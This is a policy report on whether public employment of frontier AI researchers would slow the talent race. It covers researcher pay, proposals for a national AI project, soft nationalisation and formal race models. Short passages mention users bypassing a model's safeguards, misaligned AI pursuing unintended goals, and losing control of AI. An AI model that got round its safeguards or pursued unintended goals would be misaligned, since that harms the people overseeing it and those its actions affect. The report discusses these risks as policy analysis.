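# Would Public Employment of Frontier AI Researchers Slow the Race for Talent?

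## What public employment is supposed to do

Public employment of frontier AI researchers would mean that governments, rather than competing companies, employ the people who build the most capable AI systems. A government could start a national project, expand laboratories it already owns, or join other governments in a shared project. Supporters hope this would ease competition between companies and keep dangerous know-how from spreading, while useful research continues.

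In this report, a frontier AI developer is a company or institution that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. The talent race is the competition among these developers to hire the few people who can advance those models. A damper is anything that makes that competition less intense or reduces its effect on the speed of AI development. Diffusion is the spread of technical know-how to other organisations or countries, through people, publications or theft.

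### Why a few hundred people matter

Developers train a frontier model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers against an enormous body of data. They have to decide how large the model should be, how to mix the data, which training route to take, and which of many small tricks to apply. Chinese researchers call this set of choices a recipe. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article on AI hiring, says the recipe is what companies are really buying when they recruit. People learn it by trial and error, in experiments that can each cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, and much of it is never written down. The article compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where patents never fully captured the process settings and manufacturing tricks. Know-how that people carry with them and find hard to write down is called tacit knowledge.

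A recruiter in the same article estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Matt Ward, who heads recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes looking for the 50 people in the world who can do a given job well, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). Recruiters have some reason to exaggerate scarcity because they profit from it. But when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, listed the core researchers it wanted to pursue in 2024, it also came up with only a few hundred names.

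Companies pay frontier AI researchers so much because mistakes are expensive. A frontier training run can cost more than $100 million, and one researcher who improves the method may save a good part of that. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies also bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. On his account, companies pay the premium to researchers who can relieve the tightest current bottleneck. The premium disappears when the bottleneck moves or the race ends, even if the researchers are as good as before.

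### What companies pay

Figures for individual offers come mostly from leaks and competitors, so they may be unreliable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). By comparison, the median pay of chief executives at S&P companies was $17.1 million in 2024 (Inquirer, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was the total compensation of some new hires, not a signing bonus. It also reports a package of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models. Companies also pay people to stay. Reuters reported in 2025 that OpenAI had offered a few top researchers $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in extra equity, in some cases for staying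 only one more year, and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million a year.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, at first turned down the largest offer on record, a package from Meta that might have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price. He joined Meta some months later on terms that neither side disclosed, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reported that by September 2026 he was leaving the company.

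Company accounts are firmer evidence, though they average over everyone on the payroll. OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff in 2025 and spent an average of about £2.3 million on each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average had been £1.1 million the year before, and roughly two-thirds of the 2025 pay came as shares (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*). The London office also employs sales and government-affairs staff, and the best-paid people are researchers, so a researcher there probably gets more than the average. Anthropic's prospectus puts its average cost per employee, across all staff, at $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year (cited in Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

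Chinese pay is lower but rising fast. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite packages at up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year. 华尔街见闻 reports packages above 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company, which is hard to reconcile with that ceiling. One engineer says an ordinary researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan, up from 1 million the year before.

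Many researchers leave despite this money. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, by one count that 宁明亮 cites. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team over the past year, about 30 of them for Tencent, a competitor. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, along with members of Shazeer's start-up team and its technology, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Besides money, researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

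Researchers take training recipes with them when they change employers. Zhou Chang ran multimodal pre-training at Alibaba before moving to ByteDance in 2024. ByteDance soon made advances in that area, which became the basis of its video model Seedance. One case can't show how much of this progress ByteDance would have made anyway, but public employment would have to stop this kind of transfer.

### Four ways to slow the race

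The most direct way public employment could slow AI development is by taking researchers away from the companies in the race. If only a few hundred people can do the job, a company that loses one will struggle to find a replacement. ChinaTechNews reports that about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy pre-training. Two hundred researchers spread over twelve companies makes about 17 each. If a public laboratory hired 40 of them, the companies would have about 13 each. Every company could then do less, but the remaining researchers would be scarcer and could ask for more pay. Public hiring might therefore slow development while intensifying the competition for talent.

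The effect of removing researchers from companies also depends on people remaining the bottleneck in AI development. Some researchers told Axios they think the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running short, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of improving AI. If they are right, each researcher a government hires away will slow the companies less than the one before.

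A government could instead end the bidding by controlling all the relevant jobs. With no rival employers, it would not need to pay researchers a premium to stop them from leaving for one. The effect on the speed of research is less clear. Frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and make companies pay repeatedly to recruit from the same small group. Without poaching, teams would stay together longer and might well work faster, so a policy could calm the labour market without slowing AI development.

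Governments can also enforce secrecy more strongly than companies, which have trouble keeping their methods in. Some candidates describe their team's work to a competitor during the job interview, according to 华尔街见闻, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. A government can make disclosure a crime, and it can use compartmentalisation, which means limiting each worker to the secrets that their own task requires. But someone who resigns still takes their judgement about what works to the next job, so secrecy rules contain tacit knowledge best when staff stay for a long time or when the law also limits where they may go next.

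Secrecy does not require public employment. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says American developers will more likely stay in private hands and come to resemble defence contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. Anyone who wants public employment mainly for secrecy has to explain why these measures would not be enough.

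Finally, a public employer can change what researchers work on. It could assign them to safety testing, defence against cyberattacks or scientific problems instead of the next general model, or it could tell them to build that model faster. Public employment therefore slows the race in this way only if the employer wants it slowed. According to The Cairo Review, the US government wants the best available models inside its own secure systems, on conditions it can shape.

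### Three arrangements

Proposals differ most in which other AI developers would remain alongside the public institution. Some would replace private developers with a single public project, making frontier work illegal or impractical elsewhere in the country. Others would create public laboratories that hire alongside private companies. A third group proposes a multinational laboratory that several governments fund and run together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, although versions differ on openness, membership and whether private rivals may continue.

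| Arrangement | Removal from rival firms | End of bidding | Secrecy rules | Change of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single public project | Yes, for everyone it manages to keep | Yes at home; foreign employers can still bid | Yes | Yes |
| Public laboratories beside companies | Only for people who accept a job | No; the government becomes one more bidder | For their own staff | For their own staff |
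| Multinational laboratory | For people who join, from several countries | Only if members also close or restrict private developers | Possible, if members agree on common rules | Yes, within what members agree |

Only the single project could work in all four ways, but it is also the hardest to set up. A direct takeover would raise questions of pay, governance, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that, according to The Cairo Review, could not be resolved quickly. Public laboratories that operate alongside companies are much easier to start, but researchers can decline the jobs or leave them, so these laboratories can slow the race only in proportion to the number and quality of the people who accept. A multinational laboratory could reduce competition between countries, which a national project cannot do and might make worse. But a laboratory that hires from many countries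 in order to share its results will have trouble keeping those results secret, and a member government may worry about the knowledge its partners' researchers take home.

### Forms of public employment

The legal form of the job affects all of this. Civil servants work directly for the government, under its pay scales and hiring rules. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI study of how the US government could call in AI experts during a crisis, finds that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The institute also doubts that existing pay ceilings would let the government keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries.

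A contractor-run national laboratory avoids part of that problem. The government owns the laboratory, but a university or company runs it under contract and employs the staff, so civil-service pay scales do not apply to them directly.

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period. The main American law for such loans, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets the two employers share the cost but excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier AI companies. Even if they were eligible, secondment would do little to slow the race for talent, because researchers would rejoin it when the loan ended, perhaps knowing more.

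A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, given after a background investigation. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Only citizens can obtain many of the clearances that government AI work would require, and a large share of the country's AI experts are not citizens.

### Three tests

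Each arrangement has to pass three tests: attraction (whether public employers can recruit and keep the researchers), containment (whether employing them keeps their know-how from spreading), and pace (whether research continues at a reasonable speed). Pace matters because supporters want to slow the rush between competitors, not research itself. If a government slowed the competition by hiring the companies' best scientists and giving them nothing useful to do, it would lose their research.

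These tests conflict. A laboratory that wants the widest choice of researchers has to recruit foreigners, offer short appointments and let people keep their ties to industry, each of which makes containment harder. Strict containment shrinks the pool of candidates through citizenship rules, long waits and conflict-of-interest rules that may require people to give up shares in their old company. Two-thirds of pay at OpenAI's London office is in shares, so this could be a large sacrifice. It will be smaller for the many people who have already sold. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

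Containment also slows the work. A training recipe consists largely of knowing what failed. Under compartmentalisation, a worker who is not allowed to hear about a colleague's failed experiment is liable to repeat it, using a great deal of computing power. Letting teams share more would speed the work up, but each person who left would then take more of the recipe with them.

Failing to attract researchers directly slows a laboratory's progress. The Cairo Review argues that in China, where the state has far more power to compel companies than in the United States, a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. Such a laboratory might do well on containment, but only because it would have less research that rivals wanted to steal.

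Perhaps the most awkward conflict is between attracting researchers and slowing the race. Researchers want large amounts of computing power and a say in what gets built. A government that offers both, and leaves them free to pursue the most capable models, may hire very good people, but if private developers are still operating, it will also have added another competitor to the race.

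## Proposals for a national AI project

Most people who have proposed an American national AI project want it to win a race with China, and few explain how it would get its researchers. The first such plan to reach a wide audience came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, allegedly for leaking information. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people.

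Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, took up the idea. In the first of its 32 recommendations, the commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of thinking.

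Harris and Harris (2025) examined the practical details most closely in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent 12 months on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI developers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. They want the US government to take the companies over if investors give up on them.

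| Plan | Employer | Pay | Secrecy | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Probably a joint venture or defence contractor | No plan | Secure site, vetting, monitoring, limits on leaving | Merge for the project, return to civilian products later |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Apparently the companies, under contract | No plan | No plan | Continue, with public money and priority for supplies |
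| Harris and Harris | Companies, under Energy Department supervision | No plan | New clearance process, continuous monitoring | Join one project, whose profits go partly to investors |
| Schneier and Sanders | Federal agencies | In line with the civil service | Little; the models would be open | OpenAI and Anthropic become public; others may remain |

### Who would employ the researchers

Only Schneier and Sanders would clearly put the researchers on the public payroll. They would split each company in two. Federal agencies modelled on the national laboratories would take over the research, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres, much as such utilities supply water and electricity.

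Aschenbrenner writes that the project need not make AI researchers military employees, but adds "(though it might!)". He thinks the government is more likely to deal with AI developers as it does with the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or to form a joint venture with the developers and the big cloud-computing companies. The developers would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

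The commission named its proposal after the Manhattan Project, but it is closer to a large purchasing programme. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the supplies those companies need a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation does not mention staff, though elsewhere in the same list the commission asked for money to hire in-house experts at the bureau that enforces export controls, and for a fellowship scheme to attract talent to it. The commission presumably expected the companies to do the hiring for the AGI project.

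Harris and Harris spoke to officials from dozens of departments and agencies about who should own the project. They settled on the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they talked to, including people inside the government, doubted that the government could run frontier AI research from day to day, because the field moves too fast and the government cannot commit people and money quickly enough. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to general supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. They also want an executive order that lets developers hire and dismiss people based on background checks, which implies that the developers would remain the employers.

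These are opinions from people the authors chose to interview, most of them anonymous. Still, they are the only evidence in the four plans on whether the government would be a good employer for this work, and they are discouraging.

A national project could thus leave nearly every researcher with their current employer. It would then reduce the bidding for talent only if the developers merged. The commission did not ask for a merger, and its contracts would give several companies more money to spend on the same few hundred people.

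### What they would earn

Aschenbrenner's only comment on pay is a joke about the lifestyle of today's "overcomped" AI researchers. He concedes that a secure site would be less pleasant than San Francisco, but he expects researchers to come out of duty and because the same small circle of colleagues would be there. He may be right about some of them, but his only evidence is his acquaintance with the field.

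Harris and Harris worry more about investors than about salaries. They expect the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of all US federal discretionary spending, and conclude that the government could hardly pay for the whole project. They suggest giving investors the profits from any model the project can sell securely, perhaps in proportion to each company's value when the developers merged. This arrangement might also matter to researchers, who would give up much less if their shares stayed valuable than if they received only a public salary.

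Only Schneier and Sanders name a pay policy. They would end what they call "outlandish" pay, bring salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. Given what Anthropic spends on its average employee, many people would have reason to object. Schneier and Sanders answer that the takeover would happen only after the market had turned against these companies, when other employers might no longer pay so much.

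That answer works if the whole industry collapses. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed while Google and Meta kept hiring, the government would take over two companies just as their best researchers received offers from the surviving companies. The pay policy also fits poorly with the model that Schneier and Sanders chose, since contractor-run national laboratories can pay more than the civil service. In exchange, Schneier and Sanders offer researchers a return to the mission on which both companies were founded, "if they are serious about it".

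### Secrecy and the choice of staff

Harris and Harris collected most of their evidence about staff with secrecy in mind. Current and former researchers at leading developers told them that a single insight about training could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could pass it to another in a ten-minute conversation. If so, the project would have to control who knows the ideas and whom they talk to, as well as guard the computers.

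Harris and Harris therefore call for the vetting they would expect in a weapons programme. Investigators would ask where an applicant's relatives live and check years of travel. Once hired, staff would accept continuous monitoring of their communications and hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris admit that these measures slow research and frustrate researchers. They also warn that falling behind China because of excessive security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft, and they want developers to build tools that make secure work easier.

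Strict vetting could shut out many of the people the project would need. A senior researcher at one developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad, and that a fairly high portion of employees are Chinese nationals. Intelligence professionals told them that the Chinese authorities press people overseas, including some US citizens, for information by threatening their relatives or property in China. Harris and Harris conclude that the project would have to trade security against technical depth. They would ease the problem by expanding a programme that helps national laboratories hire foreigners and by replacing the ordinary clearance process, which they consider slow and poorly informed.

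They say less about researchers who fail the checks. They write that the president has powers that could help, but they black out the details. Yet people the project turned away would keep everything they already knew, and some could take that knowledge to an employer abroad.

The share of foreign-born staff is one person's estimate, so it deserves some caution. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, but this figure is based on where they took their undergraduate degrees and does not measure how many work for American developers. Either way, citizenship rules would exclude many candidates from the project.

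Some of the burden might fall on fewer people than this implies. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need cover only the small groups who work directly with a frontier model's weights, the internal numbers learned in training. Most staff at a developer never need to read them. Rules this narrow would help prevent theft of the finished model, but they would do much less about the ten-minute conversation, because someone can know why a training method works without having access to the weights.

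Aschenbrenner goes further than the others by expecting the core team to accept "reduced freedom to leave", along with extreme vetting and work inside a sealed facility. No company can poach a researcher who is not allowed to resign, so this would restrain the talent race more surely than any salary. It also gives researchers a strong reason not to join, and he names no law or contract that would enforce it. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would go to work at a start-up if ordered to live in rural North Dakota. Both men were giving opinions, and neither had asked the engineers. Ball's objection would be weaker if a merger left no start-ups to join, though engineers could still move abroad or into other work.

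### Winning a race or slowing one

The commission wants a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, so it does not aim to slow the race. Harris and Harris also want the United States to win, but they would have the government disrupt China's AI projects and secure American developers against spies before pushing research forward. Without security, they argue, faster American research helps China at least as much as the United States. Secrecy might therefore hold research back for a time under their plan. They also want better intelligence about Chinese progress so that the United States could choose not to build superintelligence at all if it seemed impossible to control.

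Aschenbrenner explains how a project designed to win might still slow down when it mattered. He thinks competing companies will be tempted to rush through the most dangerous stage because each fears the others. A single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months after a worrying test result. But in his example, news that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead arrives at the same time as the test result. The project can wait only while it is ahead, and its existence may encourage other governments to hurry.

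The slowdown in the race for talent would also be temporary. Once the danger had passed, Aschenbrenner expects the companies to develop civilian products from the technology, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after making bombers for the military. The researchers would presumably move to this civilian work, and companies could start bidding for them again.

Schneier and Sanders come closest to proposing a slower race. They object to companies competing to impress investors with ever larger training runs, and they would limit the computing power spent on training according to its cost and benefit to the public. They object on the grounds of waste, environmental damage and the influence of profit. They regard AGI as a fanciful goal and would rather make today's kind of AI more useful. Because they want the public models to be open and transparent, their proposal would do little to contain know-how.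 Any developer that remained private could learn from the government's work and keep competing.

The three plans with any provision for secrecy or national priority come from people who want to win the race, while the one plan that would deliberately restrain training includes few measures for containment. Nobody has yet written a detailed American plan to slow the race by hiring researchers away from it, with an explanation of why they would take the jobs.

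### Control without public employment

Sam Altman has also considered a national project, though only in passing. In a Q&A on X on 28 February 2026, he said he had long felt that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that he immediately added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory." According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he also said that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. He did not say who would work for whom. The remark shows that the head of a leading developer doesn't find the idea absurd, but he was answering critics of a new military contract at the time and had good reason to sound respectful of public authority.

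The partnership Altman described resembles what some analysts call soft nationalisation. On this view, the government will gradually gain control of frontier AI through reporting duties, contracts, security rules and powers over release, while leaving the companies' ownership and staff mostly in place. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence for the United States, in which developers first have to tell the government what they are building and then need its agreement for certain uses or releases. Later they run secret projects for it in secure facilities and depend on it for business, chips and power. A full takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or there is a crisis.

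A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 gave an idea of how the early steps work. Anthropic refused a contract that did not explicitly forbid using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The administration said it would label the company a "supply-chain risk". It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can require businesses to accept government contracts. Within hours of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI signed its own deal, which it said contained the same limits in another form.

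During the dispute, the government tried to control what Anthropic supplied and showed no interest in employing its researchers. It could press the company hard because another developer was ready to replace it. That gives officials a reason to keep several private developers in business, and those developers will compete for staff. A single national project would end that competition but leave the government with one supplier.

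The dispute also gave some indication of how staff might react to working for the state. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the two contested uses, Slashdot reports. The signatories are a small minority at Google, and the count does not show how many do frontier research. But a public project with military customers would have to recruit from the same workforce, and losing a few key people over a contract does a developer considerable harm.

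An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day period in which the government can examine a new model before release, rather than a licensing system. When officials came to believe that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the government had access to the model temporarily restricted, although Anthropic disagreed. The government can evidently delay a release without owning the developer, but a delay does not slow research on the next model or reduce the bidding for researchers.

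Soft nationalisation easily passes the attraction test because nobody has to change jobs or accept a public salary. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. The engineers remain Anthropic employees. The approach could also help somewhat with containment if the government required clearances and monitoring at private developers. But a researcher with a clearance could still move to another approved company and take the training recipe along.

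China shows how a state might close that gap too. According to reports cited by Harris and Harris, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they knew possible state secrets, and local governments called headhunters who had tried to poach its staff and told them to stop. DeepSeek is a private company, so if the reports are accurate, officials restrained both the spread of know-how and the competition for talent without hiring anyone. An American government would find it much harder to do this to people who have committed no offence.

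The debate in Washington has since turned to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the major AI companies, and President Trump has shown sympathy for the idea, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other executives that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum (Fortune, 2026). In October, Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs.

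A public stake would change who profits from the researchers' work but not their employment contracts. A government that owned half of every major developer might want the companies to stop outbidding each other for researchers, since it would bear half the cost, but it would have to use its votes to stop them. The stake could also make pay disputes worse. If companies issued new shares to the government, each share a researcher already held would be worth less, giving the researcher a reason to ask for more shares or cash.

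## What economic and race models predict

Economic theory gives a first idea of what hiring researchers out of the race would do, even without a detailed plan. The simplest model is a labour market for frontier researchers in which the government is a new employer.

### Pay and private employment

Suppose companies employ L researchers and the government then hires G at the going rate. Pay has to rise until enough people want the work to fill both sets of jobs. The size of the rise depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when pay changes by one per cent. The supply elasticity, s, measures how readily higher pay draws people into the field. The demand elasticity, d, measures how readily higher pay makes companies employ fewer of them. (Economists normally write d as a negative number, but it is simpler here to drop the sign.)

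If pay rises by a fraction p, the number of researchers grows to L(1 + sp), and the number companies want falls to L(1 − dp). The market balances when

L(1 + sp) = L(1 − dp) + G

which rearranges to

p = (G/L) / (s + d)

Companies lose L × dp people, which equals G × d/(s + d). The rest of the government's hires, G × s/(s + d), are in effect newcomers whom the higher pay drew from other work.

The table applies this formula to a market of 3,000 researchers in which the government hires 300. The elasticities are guesses, and the formula gives only a rough estimate for a pay rise as large as the one in the last row.

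| Supply elasticity (s) | Demand elasticity (d) | Rise in pay | Researchers companies lose | Newcomers | Rise in companies' wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 150 | 150 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% | 50 | 250 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 150 | 150 | 43% |

In the second row, companies will pay almost anything to keep their staff, so government hiring displaces the fewest people. A good researcher can save a company enough in training costs to justify a 17 per cent rise. The company and its competitors raise pay until it attracts enough outsiders to fill the gap. The government hires 300 people, but the companies shrink by less than 2 per cent.

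That result depends on outsiders being able to do the work. For the few people who can lead a large pre-training run, s is close to zero in the short run, because newcomers need years of practice. If s is exactly zero, companies lose all 300 people however much they offer, because higher offers only change which company is left short of staff. Public hiring would therefore take the most people from companies in its first year or two, and fewer as higher pay brought in trainees.

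Economists use the term "crowding out" for a fall in private research caused by public demand for people or resources. They usually consider it a drawback, but it is the purpose of this policy. How much research as a whole loses depends on how much the 300 researchers achieve in their new jobs.

The model also treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example: the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and computing power as other researchers already had. Companies would lose far more than the headcount suggests if the government hired people of that calibre, but they would lose less if such people turned down the public jobs and less experienced colleagues took them.

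The effect of losing researchers also depends on whether they work on the same team, not just on how many leave. Losing five people from different projects may have little effect on a company, but losing five from one pre-training team could stop a training run.

A single national project needs a different calculation because it would be the only domestic employer. If it used that position to cut pay, some researchers would leave the field or the country. With s at 0.5, a 20 per cent cut would drive out about 10 per cent of them, or 300 of the 3,000. They would take their tacit knowledge with them, so the pay cut would make containment harder.

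### How competitors trade safety for speed

Fewer staff and higher pay don't make the remaining companies more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the risks that developers take when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

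Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The more capable team usually wins whatever the others do when μ is large, but a weaker team can overtake it by taking fewer safety precautions when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to beat the others, but it also raises the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more teams, so a team with many rivals has less to lose by lowering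 its safety. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1.

The next table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when μ = 2.

| What teams know | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 45% |

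In these examples, the race is safer when there are fewer teams, less enmity between them, and when the teams have less information. The model indicates the direction of these effects, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes one finishing line, no regulator and the same enmity between every pair of teams, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities is dangerous because a team can then tell when taking a risk will help it win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second-best team, so its safety level equals the gap between their capabilities divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 40 per cent with a gap of 0.6 and 70 per cent with a gap of 0.3.

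This matters for poaching, because a researcher who takes a training recipe from the leading company to its closest rival narrows the gap and can also tell the new employer how good the leader is. Public employment would make the race safer if it prevented such moves. But a public laboratory that recruited from the leader to build its own frontier model would narrow the gap itself and add another team to the race. In the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to six raises the risk from 60 to 67 per cent.

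Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They write that splitting a team up would help only in rare conditions, and that somebody would have to make sure the separated halves did not remember each other's capabilities. Researchers who moved from a company to a public laboratory would not meet that condition, because they would remember the company's capabilities.

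### Whether one project ends a race

Merging every team in the world would eliminate the risk in this model, because the remaining team would have no rivals. A national project merges only the teams in one country. Suppose everyone's capability is public, and five commercial rivals, with e at 0.5, become two national projects with full enmity towards each other. The risk of disaster would fall only from 45 to 42 per cent. With three companies at the start, it would rise from 32 to 42 per cent. A national merger can therefore make the race more dangerous if it turns commercial rivalry into hostility between states.

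*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, raises a similar doubt without using a formal model. It accepts that centralising development would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because it gives companies reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

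The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining the companies' computing power could give the United States the longer lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use partly for safety. But Forethought points out that China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently, while bureaucracy and a smaller variety of research slowed the United States. China might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop, even with a comfortable lead. This seems the most damaging point for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a longer lead makes the race safer only if someone is willing to use it for safety.

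Combining the companies into one project could also either improve or weaken containment. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but foreign spies would try harder to get in. Some of the exposure depends on the number of people and buildings, regardless of who runs the project. Merging five companies would not reduce the number of researchers who know how to train a frontier model, although it would leave them with no other domestic employer to take that knowledge to.

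Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A sole project would have no domestic competitor with the expertise to expose abuses, and its close ties to the government would leave fewer independent centres of power. Researchers who objected to the project's plans would have little leverage, because they could no longer resign and do the same work elsewhere. The same lack of alternative employers is what would make a single project effective against poaching.

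The case for a single project is stronger for someone who worries more about losing control of AI, because every project that reaches AGI is another chance for somebody to build an unsafe system. Forethought's researchers put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, where misaligned AI means AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They also assume that the US government could secure and regulate several companies, though they say they are not experts on this. A reader who rejects either assumption could reasonably prefer a single project.

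One proposed compromise fits public employment rather well. A central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The government would need to employ the small group who know the pre-training recipe, and most other AI staff could keep their current jobs. Companies would still compete for product engineers, but that competition spreads much less frontier know-how.

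Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national project would fail if its supporters' assumptions were correct. If the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, its rivals have strong reasons to steal the technology or attack the project before it succeeds. Rivals can keep up by spying if security is weak, but strong security may persuade them that they have to attack, and it may also deter the best researchers. Gathering the work in one secure place makes an attack easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

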